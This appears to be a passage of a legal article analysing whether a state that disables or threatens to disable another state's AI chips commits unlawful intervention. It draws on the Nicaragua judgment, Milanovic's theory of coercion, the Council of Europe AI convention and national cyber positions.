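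Not all these statements should be treated as evidence of customary law. In Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice treated American officials' political reasons for intervening as statements of policy, not of law. The same caution applies to a spokesperson defending a digital tax, and to Kratsios, who was promoting American exports and criticising UN bodies. Six months earlier, his government had threatened to withhold chips from countries whose digital rules it disliked. The statements are more useful for countering one particular defence, because a government that calls its own AI policy a sovereign matter will struggle to argue that another country's is not.

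### Choosing a supplier

The closest precedent for A's demand that B drop a rival supplier is the US campaign against Huawei. During Trump's first term, the United States pressed governments around the world, many of them allies, to keep the Chinese company's equipment out of their 5G networks. Milanovic has no doubt that this interfered with their reserved domain, because choosing one vendor over another for an infrastructure project is an internal decision and no international obligation governs that choice as such. Whether the pressure was also coercive is a separate question.

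The same reasoning applies readily to accelerators, since B's chips run public services much as 5G equipment carries public communications. There may be exceptions. For example, if B has joined an agreement that opens government contracts to foreign bidders, it cannot exclude a bidder simply for being foreign. But it can usually still choose among bids on price, quality and security, which is enough to satisfy the discretion test.

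The Nicaragua judgment gives the choice of an economic system, such as socialism or a market economy, only as an example of what is protected. A could still argue that a purchase order is too small to count, and the argument has some force, since a dispute over office printers wouldn't threaten a country's independence. But B's purchase determines which foreign government will be able to influence its tax office and hospitals for years. The size of the decision also seems easier to weigh when assessing coercion, because a court can then ask how hard A pressed and what B stood to lose.

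Germany has taken a similar view about energy. It objected to US sanctions against the Nord Stream II pipeline, which was to bring gas from Russia, as interference in its internal affairs (Willmer 2023, *Does Digitalization Reshape the Principle of Non-Intervention?*). Like the Huawei campaign, the sanctions affected a country's choice of supplier. Willmer treats the objection as a rare case of a Western state alluding to non-intervention outside cyber disputes, and warns that political and legal uses of the principle are hard to tell apart. The objection is therefore modest evidence, though it shows that a large importing country can regard a commercial project as its own affair.

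### What to train

For its national language model, the third system in the invented case, B must choose which languages the model will handle, which texts it will learn from and what answers it will give about the country's history. These choices are close to the choice of a "cultural system" in the Nicaragua judgment, and they remain B's even if another government dislikes the answers. International law does limit how B may use the model. B could not lawfully train one to help its police persecute a minority, for example, because states are not free to choose persecution.

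Harm across borders is a harder case. Ziegler notes that international rules increasingly govern a state's use of its own territory when the effects reach other countries, as with pollution, and lists the hazards of modern technology among the facts that bring more subjects under international law. Suppose that B is training a model that would be very good at finding flaws in other countries' banking software. A has an obvious interest in that project, but that interest alone does not legally limit B. The Permanent Court of International Justice said in 1923 that matters could remain within a state's jurisdiction even if they "very closely concern the interests of more than one State". On that view, the training run remains B's decision unless A can point to a treaty or a customary duty that restricts it.

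### How much computing to own

A might object more to the size of B's data centres than to any one model. The International Court of Justice addressed a similar complaint in the Nicaragua case. The United States considered Nicaragua's military build-up excessive and took it as proof of aggressive intent. The Court called the allegation irrelevant and did not decide whether it was true. It held that international law limits a state's level of armaments only through rules the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise, and that this holds for every state. In the same part of the judgment, the Court considered Nicaragua's ideology and alliances and found no rule of customary law against either.

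If a state may own as many tanks as it likes until it accepts a limit, B should be all the more free to own as many accelerators as it likes, since most of them do civilian work. The Court's reasoning depends on the absence of a limiting rule, not on anything specific to weapons, and no general rule limits computing capacity either. A's suspicion that 50,000 accelerators must be meant for something hostile would be no more relevant than the American suspicion about Nicaragua's army.

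The passage has limits as a precedent, however. The Court was rejecting an excuse for mining harbours and arming rebels, and did not need to define the reserved domain, although it did say that militarisation bore on both domestic and foreign policy. It also addressed only how many arms a state may own. A state may keep a large army and still break the law by sending it across a border, just as B may own a large data centre and break the law by using it to attack A's power grid.

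Ownership and use are harder to separate for computing than for tanks. A tank in a depot harms nobody, but the amount of computing that goes into a model helps determine what the model can do. A could argue that the amount of computing is therefore itself the danger. That is a good reason to negotiate a limit, as governments have done for nuclear weapons on much the same grounds, but it does not show that a limit already binds states that have not accepted one. The Court stated its principle "without exception" in 1986, when several states had nuclear arsenals.

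The comparison with weapons also helps A. One state's freedom to own arms has never obliged another to sell it any, and governments have long controlled arms exports. If accelerators resemble weapons, A may refuse to supply them for similar reasons.

### The choice and the chips

A's best defence is to build on that last point and concede nearly everything else. A would say that B may adopt whatever AI policy it likes, but that the rule protects B's choice of policy and does not entitle it to foreign chips that keep working. The Nicaragua judgment offers some support, because the International Court of Justice said that a state may end a trade relationship whenever it chooses, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to continue. A's export policy is also A's to decide, so each side can appeal to its own reserved domain on this point.

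This defence rests on a confusion between the decision A is trying to change and the means it uses to change it. The first element of the test concerns the decision, which in the threatened shutdown is B's choice of supplier. The chips are only the means. Suppose A threatened to stop buying B's coffee unless B rewrote its election law. B has no right to sell coffee to A, but its election law is still its own affair. Likewise, in August 2025 the chips were the means and digital regulation was the target, so European governments did not need a right to American chips to say that the regulation was theirs to decide. Whether a state may use an otherwise lawful refusal to trade as a threat is a question about coercion.

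A state can use one threat to back several demands. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies closed their airspace to Qatar, disrupted its trade and made thirteen demands. Milanovic considers most of these demands clear interference in Qatar's own affairs, including those to close the Al Jazeera television network and reduce ties with Iran. He makes a possible exception for demands that Qatar stop conduct already forbidden by international law, such as its alleged support for terrorist organisations. If A told B in one letter to drop its rival supplier and to stop breaking into A's banks, only the first demand would concern a matter that B may decide freely.

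A's defence is stronger when the shutdown is silent, because without a demand B has no separate policy to point to. B would have to argue that the shutdown affects its decision to use AI to run its tax system and hospitals, and to own the computing for it. A could answer that B is still free to make these decisions and only lacks the equipment, just as a country may choose to heat its homes with gas without having a claim to anyone else's gas.

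That answer is persuasive for future deliveries but much weaker for the 45,000 installed chips, because B has paid for them and they are on its territory. How a government uses its own machines in its own tax office is clearly a domestic matter. Kratsios encouraged foreign buyers to see the hardware as theirs when he said of American companies and AI infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." A sales speech creates no legal right, but a government that sold hardware with that promise could hardly claim later that running it was never the buyer's own affair.

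Licences and rented computing lie between these cases. If B bought chips knowing they would need periodic authorisation, it accepted that an outsider would have some say over whether they ran. If it rents computing from a foreign cloud company, it owns no chips at all. A contract with a company is not an international obligation, so neither arrangement removes B's health or tax policy from its reserved domain. But both make it harder for B to argue that A has interfered with B's property. If A attaches a demand, how it would cut off the computing makes no difference to this element. Refusing to renew a licence until B repeals its AI law puts pressure on the same decision as threatening to disable the chips outright.

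## When international obligations remove the freedom to decide

In the treaty shutdown, State B gave up some of its freedom over AI by agreeing with State A to limit the computing power it uses to train a model. B then exceeded the limit, and A responded by disabling 45,000 of B's chips. B could call this unlawful intervention, and A could reply that the size of the training run stopped being B's internal affair when B accepted the limit.

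### Milanovic's argument

Milanovic has developed A's reply into a general argument. The Nicaragua test protects only matters that a state may decide freely, and no state may decide freely whether to keep its international obligations. If an obligation leaves a state only one lawful course, the decision falls outside the reserved domain, and pressure to follow that course is not intervention, however coercive. This holds only if the other state uses the pressure strictly to secure compliance. If it demands more, the rule against intervention applies to the extra demand.

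Milanovic's main example is incitement to genocide. Suppose an army is using social media to call directly and publicly for the destruction of an ethnic group, and another state stops it with a cyber operation that shuts down the army's accounts or disrupts internet access. The operation may well be coercive, since it prevents the army from continuing. But no state is free to choose to incite genocide, so Milanovic concludes that the operation is not intervention. It might still violate the target's sovereignty or some other rule, depending on how the operators carried it out.

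The argument therefore removes only one ground for calling an act unlawful. If A's pressure breaks a trade agreement or violates B's sovereignty, A still needs a legal excuse, such as the law of countermeasures. If the pressure breaks no other rule, it is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act.

Milanovic prefers this approach to the usual one of arguing about what coercion means. The rule against intervention has no exception for pressure in a good cause, so governments that approve of particular sanctions tend to deny that the sanctions are coercive. He thinks this has distorted the concept of coercion. In his view, some of the trade restrictions that states imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine are probably coercive, but they are not intervention in Russia's affairs, because Russia has no right to use force against Ukraine and no discretion in the matter.

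This reading fits the wording of the Nicaragua judgment well, but how much it helps A depends on exactly what B promised.

### Four variations on the treaty shutdown

Suppose the treaty caps any single training run at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and B's run has reached 1.5 × 10²⁶. B is training the model on 30,000 of the chips from A. Its tax office and hospitals use the other 15,000, plus the 5,000 from other makers.

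An exact limit like this one gives B no discretion to exceed it. If A disables the 30,000 training chips and offers to restore them once B ends the run, A is demanding only what B already owes, which on Milanovic's argument is not intervention. A would go too far if it kept the chips off after B had complied, or if it also told B to delete the model when the treaty did not require that.

The result changes if the treaty sets only a goal. Suppose B must take effective measures to stop its models from helping hackers attack other countries, and has chosen to test each model before release and restrict who can use it. A thinks only smaller training runs would be safe. Milanovic notes that a rule may compel a state to reach a result and still leave it a lot of discretion over how to do so. A shutdown meant to impose a cap on the size of training runs would then interfere with B's choice of means,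 which belongs to its reserved domain. If B had taken no measures, A could press it to adopt some, but could not insist on a cap unless nothing else would work.

B might also dispute the breach, arguing that the extra 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations went into a separate project to adjust the finished model and that the treaty does not count such work, while A treats all the work as a single run. In Milanovic's view, B must actually have been in breach, and A's sincere belief that it was is not enough. If a tribunal later agreed with B, the training would have been B's own affair all along, and a coercive shutdown would have been unlawful intervention. The 1923 Nationality Decrees opinion is consistent with this, since the Court did not assume that Britain was right about what the treaties meant.

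In the hardest variation, A disables all 45,000 chips, including the 15,000 that did no training. Milanovic's argument gives two answers, depending on how A uses the shutdown. If A offers to restore everything once B ends the run, the outage is leverage for a demand that B is already obliged to meet. The harm used to back such a demand need not be related to its subject, so he would assess the damage to hospitals under rules other than the one against intervention.

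He treats an act differently if it directly takes control of a sovereign matter away from another government. In one of his examples, a state funds rebels in a neighbouring country because the neighbour is funding rebels in that state, and it offers to stop if the neighbour does. The funding is meant to make the neighbour obey the law, but it is still intervention, and only the law of countermeasures can excuse it. A deliberate shutdown of B's hospitals and tax office looks much like this. The treaty limited B's training runs and left B in full control of its health and tax systems, so A would be taking away control that B had never promised to give up.

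A would then have to defend the wider shutdown as a countermeasure. Under the International Law Commission's rules, a countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and must not affect obligations that protect fundamental human rights. A would struggle to justify disabling hospital software because B had exceeded the training limit, especially if A could have disabled the training chips alone. If B had left the treaty before exceeding the limit, treaty law would determine whether the promise still bound it.

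### Which obligations on AI bind states in late 2026

B's exact limit is hypothetical, and no treaty in force sets a comparable cap on training. The closest thing to a general AI treaty is the 2024 framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It requires parties to ensure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to address the risks from private companies.

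The convention has 21 signatures, including from Canada, Japan and the United States (Council of Europe, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years*, 2026). To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and was still the only one to have done so at the start of September. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The convention therefore cannot enter into force before 2027. Until then, signing it creates little more than a duty not to defeat its purpose.

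Even if the convention were in force, it would leave B free to decide most of what A might object to. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs would fall under that exclusion. Each party must assess whether to ban certain uses of AI, but only where "it considers such uses incompatible" with those values. Parties that disagree about what the convention means must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, and neither can take the other to court under the convention.

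The drafters of the Council of Europe's AI convention deliberately left states room to decide how to carry out its broad principles. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) explains that an earlier feasibility study saw several advantages in a framework convention of this kind. It would avoid detailed obligations that might be premature, make states more willing to join, and avoid rigid rules that could hold back innovation. For private companies, the convention allows parties to declare either that they will apply its principles or that they will take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*), the European Union will apply the principles through its own AI Act, while Ukraine, which has signed but not ratified, has opted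 for other measures.

Stoyanova argues that general wording does not necessarily weaken the obligations, and some of them are fairly definite. For example, where a party's international obligations require a remedy for human rights violations, it must give the people affected an effective way to complain to the authorities. If A and B were both parties and B gave its hospital patients no way to complain, A could press B to create one. But A could not insist that B set up a new AI regulator if an existing body could handle the complaints.

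Human rights treaties already bind most states and apply to AI even though they don't mention it. In flagrant cases, such as hospital software that discriminates by race, these treaties leave B no freedom to decide. Ordinary cases are less clear because, as Stoyanova notes, human rights standards on AI are not yet precise. A would find it hard to show, for instance, that the law already fixes how often a doctor must check the software's decisions. The ban on developing biological weapons is much more exact and applies whatever tools a state uses, so a model that B trained to design a pathogen for its army would not be B's internal affair.

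States also have a customary duty to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other countries. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships of the mines in its waters, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Later environmental disputes developed a duty to take reasonable care against serious cross-border damage. No international court has applied either duty to AI, but they could plausibly cover a model that is very good at finding flaws in foreign banks' software. B might have to guard the model against theft and keep criminals from using it. Because the duty is to take reasonable care, B would normally choose the precautions itself. A could demand that B protect the model but could not, on this basis alone, dictate how large the model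 may be.

Voluntary pledges and proposed treaties do not remove any of B's freedom to decide. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, governments including China and the United States acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they accepted no legal limit on developing it. Similarly, Nicaragua's new leaders told the Organization of American States in 1979 that they would hold free elections, and the United States later accused them of breaking their word. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that this promise was a political pledge without legal force.

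The Court added that even if Nicaragua's promise had been binding, the United States could not have insisted on its fulfilment, because Nicaragua had made it to the Organization. On that reasoning, as in the 1923 opinion, only a state to which B owes an obligation can rely on it. Milanovic's argument depends on whether the target has an obligation, so it must also require that the obligation be owed to the state acting against the target. A meets that condition in the treaty shutdown.

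### Objections to letting states enforce the law themselves

Milanovic concedes that his argument leaves room for states to enforce international law on their own. He considers some such enforcement unavoidable in a legal system without a central authority.

One objection is that A would be judging its own case, since it would decide what the treaty means, whether B has broken it, and whether to send the command. Milanovic replies that the same is true of countermeasures, and that in both cases a state that gets the law wrong is responsible for the consequences. The comparison is fair, but before taking countermeasures a state must normally call on the other to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. Under Milanovic's argument, A would have to do none of this unless the shutdown broke another rule. The threat of later responsibility may also be a weak deterrent, since no court may have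 jurisdiction, and a ruling could come years after the hospitals lost their software. Governments that negotiate a real limit on training would do well to have an independent body decide whether a party has exceeded it.

The rule against intervention also would not require the shutdown to be proportionate. If B went over the limit by 1 per cent and A kept every chip off for a year, the rule would not prohibit the shutdown, so long as A used it only as leverage to make B comply. Milanovic answers that other rules deal with excessive harm. Sanctions that cut a population off from food or medicine may violate human rights, and a state that breaks a trade agreement must show that its breach was a lawful countermeasure.

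That answer works only if another rule covers the shutdown. The United Kingdom does not accept that a remote act can breach sovereignty as such, and lawyers disagree about how far a state owes human rights duties to people it harms from a distance. A government that took the narrowest view of both questions might conclude that a year-long shutdown broke no rule. Milanovic avoids this result because he thinks cyber operations can violate sovereignty, and he describes the British position as isolated. But his argument is much less safe when applied by a government that rejects the sovereignty rule, which is the main protection B has left.

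The last worry is that states could escape the conditions for countermeasures by describing their pressure as law enforcement. Milanovic replies that these conditions apply only to acts that would otherwise be unlawful, so a state that breaks no rule doesn't have to meet them. This is convincing for the sales stop if A never promised to keep selling, because A would then need no excuse for stopping. But most governments that have taken a position on sovereignty would probably expect A to justify a command that stops machines inside B's territory. A would then have to meet all the conditions, including proportionality.

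### Whether a good motive matters

Now suppose that B has made no promise to A and is training a model that A's scientists believe could help terrorists kill millions of people. A disables the chips to prevent this and seeks no concession for itself. A's motive is very good, but under the Friendly Relations Declaration no state has the right to intervene "for any reason whatever".

In Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice considered the American claim that the Sandinistas were violating human rights, and held that the protection of human rights, "a strictly humanitarian objective", was not compatible with mining ports or arming the contras. The ruling shows that a good cause does not by itself make a method of intervention lawful, but the Court was dealing with force, so its reasoning does not settle every case involving milder methods.

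A's purpose still matters, as distinct from its motive. Its purpose is what it is trying to make B do or stop doing, and its motive is why it wants that. Several governments require an intention to coerce, and Milanovic thinks such a requirement would keep the rule from becoming too broad, but he does not require any particular motive. If A disables the chips to stop the training run, it intends to override B's decision, whether it acts from fear of a catastrophe or to help its own AI companies.

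There are good reasons to keep motives out of the test. Wu (2023), in *Challenging Paternalistic Interference*, examines pressure that outsiders claim to apply for the benefit of the target state or its people, such as aid with political conditions. Wu argues that benevolent purposes often conceal selfish ones, that such pressure reflects arrogance towards weaker countries, and that it deprives them of their autonomy as political communities. In one example, which reverses the usual roles, China demands that the United States legalise abortion and ban gun possession nationwide, and threatens to sanction the individuals behind the existing policies. Americans who approved of both reforms might still deny that China had any right to impose them.

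The danger of pretext is especially serious with AI because A's companies may compete with B's, and A may have to keep secret the evidence that B's model is dangerous. B would then have no way to tell a safety measure from an attack on a commercial rival. But Wu's point about autonomy is weaker here, because a country has a much stronger claim to make mistakes that harm itself than to run a risk that would fall mainly on people elsewhere.

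In Milanovic's argument, whether A's pressure counts as intervention depends on B's obligations. If B is failing to take reasonable care against serious harm to other countries, A may press it to do so without intervening in B's own affairs. If B has taken reasonable care and A wants a wider margin of safety, the decision remains B's, and a coercive shutdown would be unlawful intervention even if A turned out to be right about the danger. This is harsh on a government that sincerely expects a disaster, but a rule that excused sincere fear would mostly benefit the few governments able to disable other countries' chips, and they would usually decide for themselves whether their fear was reasonable. Whether the UN Security Council could authorise the shutdown and whether A could plead necessity or self-defence are separate legal questions.

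## Shutdown as a threat to extract a concession

State A threatens to disable 45,000 of State B's chips unless B drops a rival supplier. B has made no commitments about whom it buys from, so the choice falls within its reserved domain. A breaks the rule against intervention only if the threat is also coercive.

Milanovic calls this kind of pressure coercion-as-extortion. One state makes a demand on a matter that the other may decide freely, and threatens harm if the other refuses. After a refusal, the threatening state may inflict the harm to change the other's mind. B's cabinet can still weigh the tax office and the hospitals against the rival's contract and decide to keep the contract. But A has made keeping it more damaging to B, for reasons unrelated to the quality or price of anyone's chips.

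A demand alone is never coercive, so A may ask B to drop the supplier as often as it likes. The threatened harm can be unrelated to the demand. For example, A would be extorting the same concession if it threatened to bar B's airline from its airports.

### What counts as compelling a state

Few governments have published a general definition of coercion. The Dutch government's 2019 definition appears in *Prohibition of intervention*, a collection of national positions from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. It defines coercion as compelling a state to act, or not act, in a way "that it would not otherwise voluntarily pursue", and the aim must be to change the target's behaviour. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual (2017) describes coercion as "an affirmative act designed to deprive another State of its freedom of choice". The Council of the European Union (2024)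 likewise said in a declaration on cyberspace that coercion could mean compelling a state to pursue or give up a course of action.

A state can act "involuntarily" and still have a choice. If B drops the rival to protect its hospitals, it does so deliberately, as a shopkeeper does when handing the till to a robber. B acts against its will because it would have decided differently without the threat. But a buyer who gives in to a supplier's hard bargaining would also have decided differently without the pressure, so these definitions identify the kind of pressure that matters but not how much of it is too much.

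If the chips need periodic licences, A could stop them by doing nothing. But telling B that its licences will lapse unless it changes supplier is itself an act, so the words "affirmative act" in the Tallinn definition give A only limited help.

Coercion-as-extortion always involves an intention to make the target comply with the demand. National laws on blackmail and extortion contain a similar requirement. A threat works only if the target hears it, so the target always knows about the pressure, and the intention is rarely hard to prove. A state that attaches a threat to a demand can hardly deny that it wanted to influence the answer.

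Disabling chips out of anger or revenge is different from doing so to extract a concession. White (2025), in *The Silent Treatment*, a presentation on the cutting of undersea cables, quotes the Tallinn Manual's list of conduct that is not coercion, which includes "retribution, mere maliciousness and the like". Suppose B has already signed with the rival, and A disables the chips as a punishment, without offering to restore them in return for anything. A has harmed B badly but is not seeking a concession, so B would have to rely on another rule, such as sovereignty, or argue that A has taken control of its public services.

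### Failed threats and bluffs

A's threat could end in four ways. B might refuse and A might do nothing. B might give in before A shuts down any chips. B might refuse, lose the chips, and drop the rival after six weeks without tax assessments. Or B might refuse, lose the chips, move its hospital software onto the 5,000 chips from other makers, and hold out, as Cuba has against the US embargo and Qatar did against its neighbours' blockade.

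Milanovic would treat all four as coercion, because in each case A has put illegitimate pressure on a decision that belonged to B. The harm in the last two cases makes A's conduct worse and affects how much compensation A would owe.

In a 2023 speech, *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*, Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, gave the main reasons for ignoring whether coercion succeeds. A rule that required success would penalise resilient states and reward attackers for failing. It could also make the same act lawful against one country and unlawful against another. If A sent identical threats to B and to State C, and only C had enough spare chips to refuse, A would have intervened in B's affairs but not in C's. C could then not justify countermeasures as a response to intervention. However, Krass presented this as a question for further study, and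 said that the test for coercion seems most clearly satisfied when a state has actually been compelled.

The African Union (2024) went further in its common position on cyberspace, which states that an unsuccessful attempt at intervention is unlawful, that threats can be coercive, and that pressure need not remove all of the target's freedom of choice. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, written by the person who drafted the position, calls it rich evidence of what states believe the law to be, because all 55 member states could take part in negotiating it. The Tallinn Manual also says that an attempt need not succeed to be unlawful. The position is not entirely independent of the manual, since the manual's editors, including Milanovic, taught in the training programme that preceded the negotiations. But African jurists gave critical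 commentary during the training, and governments then argued over the draft until January 2024.

Some governments have used language that suggests otherwise. According to the CCDCOE collection, Romania requires a causal link between the coercive act and an effect on the target's affairs, and the Czech Republic also wants to consider such a link. A threat that B ignored might not be intervention under Romania's wording. If A went on to disable the hospital software, B could point to that as the effect, even if B never changed supplier. The disagreement therefore matters most when A makes a threat, B refuses, and nothing else happens.

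In that case too, the view that a threat can be unlawful even if it fails seems better. Helal (2019), in *On Coercion in International Law*, points out that a test based on results would clear Austria-Hungary of coercing Serbia with its ultimatum of July 1914, because Serbia did not comply. Under such a test, B also could not complain until it had given in, which would be too late for the rule to be useful.

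A might also be bluffing. It may never have meant to send the command, or the chips may have no off-switch. For Milanovic, A must intend the threat to change B's decision but need not intend to carry it out. B need only have reasonable grounds to take the threat seriously. Since B cannot easily rule out a hidden function in its chips, it could reasonably believe A, and the threat could be unlawful intervention even if no switch exists.

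### How serious the threatened harm must be

Attempts to influence another state range from a polite request, which clearly isn't coercive, to a threat to invade, which clearly is. Milanovic describes three possible thresholds for coercion in the cases between, and governments could also combine them.

The narrowest threshold covers force, support for armed rebels, and any other category of harm that states specifically agree to add. Governments that impose economic sanctions have reason to favor it, because states have never agreed to add sanctions. It is also predictable. But a new method of pressure would fall outside the rule until governments had agreed to include it by name, and most have published no view on how the rule applies to cyber operations. Krass objected to any test limited to force, because a separate rule against intervention makes sense only if it also covers acts short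 of force.

Under another approach, a threat is coercive if the threatened act would breach an obligation owed to the target state or violate the rights of its nationals. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, at the request of the United States. China then detained two Canadians, apparently on invented charges, to get her released. Because the detentions violated the two men's rights, China's pressure on Canada would count as coercion.

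This rights threshold uses lines that international law has already drawn, so A can work out in advance whether it would cross them. Critics could say it adds little, since nearly everything it would catch is already unlawful. It adds most in the case of threats, because international law arguably has no general ban on threatening to violate another state's sovereignty, only on violating it. Under this threshold, if A attaches such a threat to a demand about B's suppliers, the threat is itself unlawful intervention, even if A never sends the shutdown command.

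Under the severity threshold, a threat is coercive if the harm is grave enough, whether or not the harm would be lawful by itself. Milanovic favours including severe harm of this kind, with a fairly high threshold, and would consider the strength of both states and how far one depends on the other. The approach reflects how extortion works, since a graver threat puts more pressure on the decision. But some cases are still hard to classify. Greece spent years blocking what is now North Macedonia from joining NATO and the European Union because it objected to the name Macedonia. A country's name is plainly its own affair, and membership mattered a great deal to the country's government, yet many diplomats would call this hard bargaining rather than coercion.

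Helal rejects tests based on a measure's impact. He argues that causation is very hard to prove in international relations, and that such tests could condemn even slight and lawful pressure if it happened to work. These are good objections to a test based on what a threat achieved, but they are weaker against one based on how much harm the state threatened. That test would cover the 1914 ultimatum but not a trivial threat, even if the target gave in to it.

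Helal instead looks at the means a state uses and judges all the parts of a campaign together. He calls unlawful intervention a "composite breach", made up of separate acts that serve a single purpose. Suppose A threatens to stop selling chips to B, offers a cheap loan to replace the rival's equipment, and switches off 500 of B's chips for a weekend as a warning. The International Court of Justice examined American measures against Nicaragua one at a time, and under that approach the loan and the sales threat might well be lawful. Helal would treat them as parts of the same unlawful intervention as the weekend shutdown. Without the shutdown or some other unlawful measure, though, he would generally regard the economic pressure as lawful.

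### The comparison with blackmail

A could break the law by threatening to do something it has every right to do. Many national legal systems accept the same result in the crime of blackmail. A man who knows that a colleague has committed a theft may report it to the police, and he may ask the colleague for a loan. But if he threatens to go to the police unless he gets the money, he commits a crime, because he is using the threat to control someone else's decision.

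The sales stop has the same structure if A attaches a demand to it. Without a trade agreement, A is free to refuse to sell B new chips, and it is free to ask B to drop the rival. Milanovic uses the comparison to show that combining two lawful acts could, in principle, produce unlawful coercion.

The comparison with blackmail does not prove that international law has taken the same step. Legislatures made blackmail a crime, whereas a customary rule needs the general practice and agreement of states, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat the US embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. National laws also permit some threats. English law punishes only "unwarranted" demands, and German law punishes a threat only if it is reprehensible in view of its aim. A union leader may threaten a strike to win higher pay for the members but not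 to obtain a private payment. The rule against intervention contains no such test, because it forbids intervention for any reason.

For Milanovic, the reserved domain excludes many ordinary demands, since a demand that B keep its legal obligations falls outside the rule. But some would still be caught. For example, A might refuse to sell B more chips unless B stops reselling them to a country under A's embargo. B may have no legal duty to stop, and losing the supply could hurt it badly. Yet A is only setting conditions on what happens to its own exports, as governments have done for decades. If severity were the only test, that condition could be unlawful intervention. A workable test would need a very high threshold of severity, or would have to consider how closely the threat is connected to the demand.

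### Germany's comparison with other kinds of coercion

In its 2021 position paper, Germany says that cyber measures may be prohibited intervention if they are "comparable in scale and effect to coercion in non-cyber contexts", which avoids setting an abstract threshold. The foreign state must significantly influence or thwart the target state's internal processes, and the target's will must be "manifestly bent". Germany also requires that the foreign state intend to intervene, and it warns against finding coercion too quickly.

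Whether a shutdown counts as coercion depends on which non-cyber case one compares it with. If A's agents walked into B's data centre and padlocked the racks until B changed supplier, hardly anyone would doubt that this was coercion, but if A's manufacturer stopped delivering spare parts, most lawyers would see a trade dispute. A disabling command looks more like the padlock, because it stops B's own machines without B's consent. Letting a licence expire is more like withholding spare parts, at least if B accepted the licence when it bought the chips. Germany's wording also leaves some doubt about whether a failed threat is coercion, since a state that refuses to give in has arguably not had its will bent.

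### The threatened shutdown under each threshold

In the original threat, a command would stop all 45,000 chips. The table below varies the method or the number of chips to show where the thresholds lead to different answers. In each row, A makes the threat to get B to drop the rival.

| What A threatens | Force or an agreed category | Breach of rights | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling 45,000 chips until B gives in | Unsettled | Yes, if a remote command can breach sovereignty | Yes |
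| Destroying the same chips by blowing their fuses | More likely | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Letting the licences of 45,000 chips lapse | Probably not | Only if A has a duty to renew them | Yes |
| Disabling 500 chips for a weekend | No | Yes, if a remote command can breach sovereignty | No |
| Stopping sales of new chips | No | Only if A has a duty to keep selling | Uncertain |

Several governments have described examples similar to the one in the first row. According to the CCDCOE collection, Norway would treat a cyber operation as intervention if it temporarily shut down critical infrastructure, such as power or telecommunications, to compel a state to act. Singapore gives the example of attacks on its infrastructure that aim to coerce its government. Canada mentions disrupting a gas pipeline to make a state change its position in energy negotiations. Accelerators used to triage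 hospital patients could reasonably count as critical infrastructure too.

However, three governments do not make a general agreement, and their examples involve operations that are carried out, not just threatened. B would also need to rely on the view of Costa Rica and the African Union that a threat can be enough. The EU declaration mentions cloud services, but Hogan Lovells' *EU Council approves a declaration on the application of international law* summarises it as saying that only "coercive interference" with them may be prohibited. The declaration therefore doesn't help B prove that the interference was coercive.

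A threat to destroy the chips is more likely to meet the narrowest threshold. EJIL: Talk! reports that, under the African position, a cyber operation that permanently disables critical infrastructure may amount to a use of force. Governments that agree would treat A's threat as a threat of force, which is coercive on any view. A reversible shutdown would be harder to classify as a use of force.

Under the rights threshold, most governments that have taken a position on sovereignty would probably side with B about the command. On the British view of sovereignty, B would have to find another obligation that the shutdown would break, such as one under a trade agreement, or a human rights duty to patients in B if A owes any duties to people outside its territory. B could not cite the rule against intervention, because the threshold is meant to determine whether A has broken that rule.

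The severity and rights thresholds differ most sharply in the rows on licences and the weekend shutdown. An expired licence could harm B almost exactly as much as a disabling command, so the two are equivalent under the severity threshold but not under the rights threshold, because A may have no legal duty to keep renewing. Shutting down 500 chips, 1 per cent of B's capacity, for a weekend would do so little damage that B could easily put up with it. It would still be coercive under the rights threshold, because it might breach B's sovereignty.

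Neither result is fully satisfactory. It would be strange if A could escape the rule by designing chips that stop unless someone renews them, and a government that wanted leverage with little legal risk would have good reason to choose that design. The severity threshold gives the more sensible answer here, but it has less support from states when the threatened harm is lawful.

### Holding a switch without using it

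Now suppose that B's chips contain an off-switch and both governments know it, but A has never mentioned it in their dealings. B may still drop the rival to be safe. The switch has influenced B, but A has not demanded anything or threatened any harm, so there is no coercion-as-extortion.

Helal similarly regards acquiring and testing weapons, building bases and moving troops as lawful ways to pressure other states, but treats threats of force as coercion. A state with a heavily armed neighbour may choose its policies very carefully without being the victim of intervention. Many states also have civilian leverage, such as control over a neighbour's electricity supply, and would hardly accept a rule that made merely having it unlawful.

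The African Union's definition of coercion might reach a little further, since it covers a policy meant to "impose restraints on the will" of another state. If A's government had required off-switches in exported chips so that buyers would defer to it, B could argue that installing them was part of such a policy. B would need good evidence of that purpose, and each case would still depend on its facts. A secret switch cannot pressure B while B doesn't know about it, but using the hidden access to enter B's systems could violate B's sovereignty.

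Veiled warnings are harder to classify. A week before B awards its next contract, A's trade minister might remark that countries which work with the rival cannot expect their AI systems to stay reliable, and later call this technical advice. Before February 2022, Russian officials denied that they were threatening to invade Ukraine, but their language and the troops on the border made the threat clear. Similarly, the minister's remark would start to look like a threat if A had also ordered the manufacturer to prepare a disabling command, or if a few hundred of B's accelerators failed without explanation that week.

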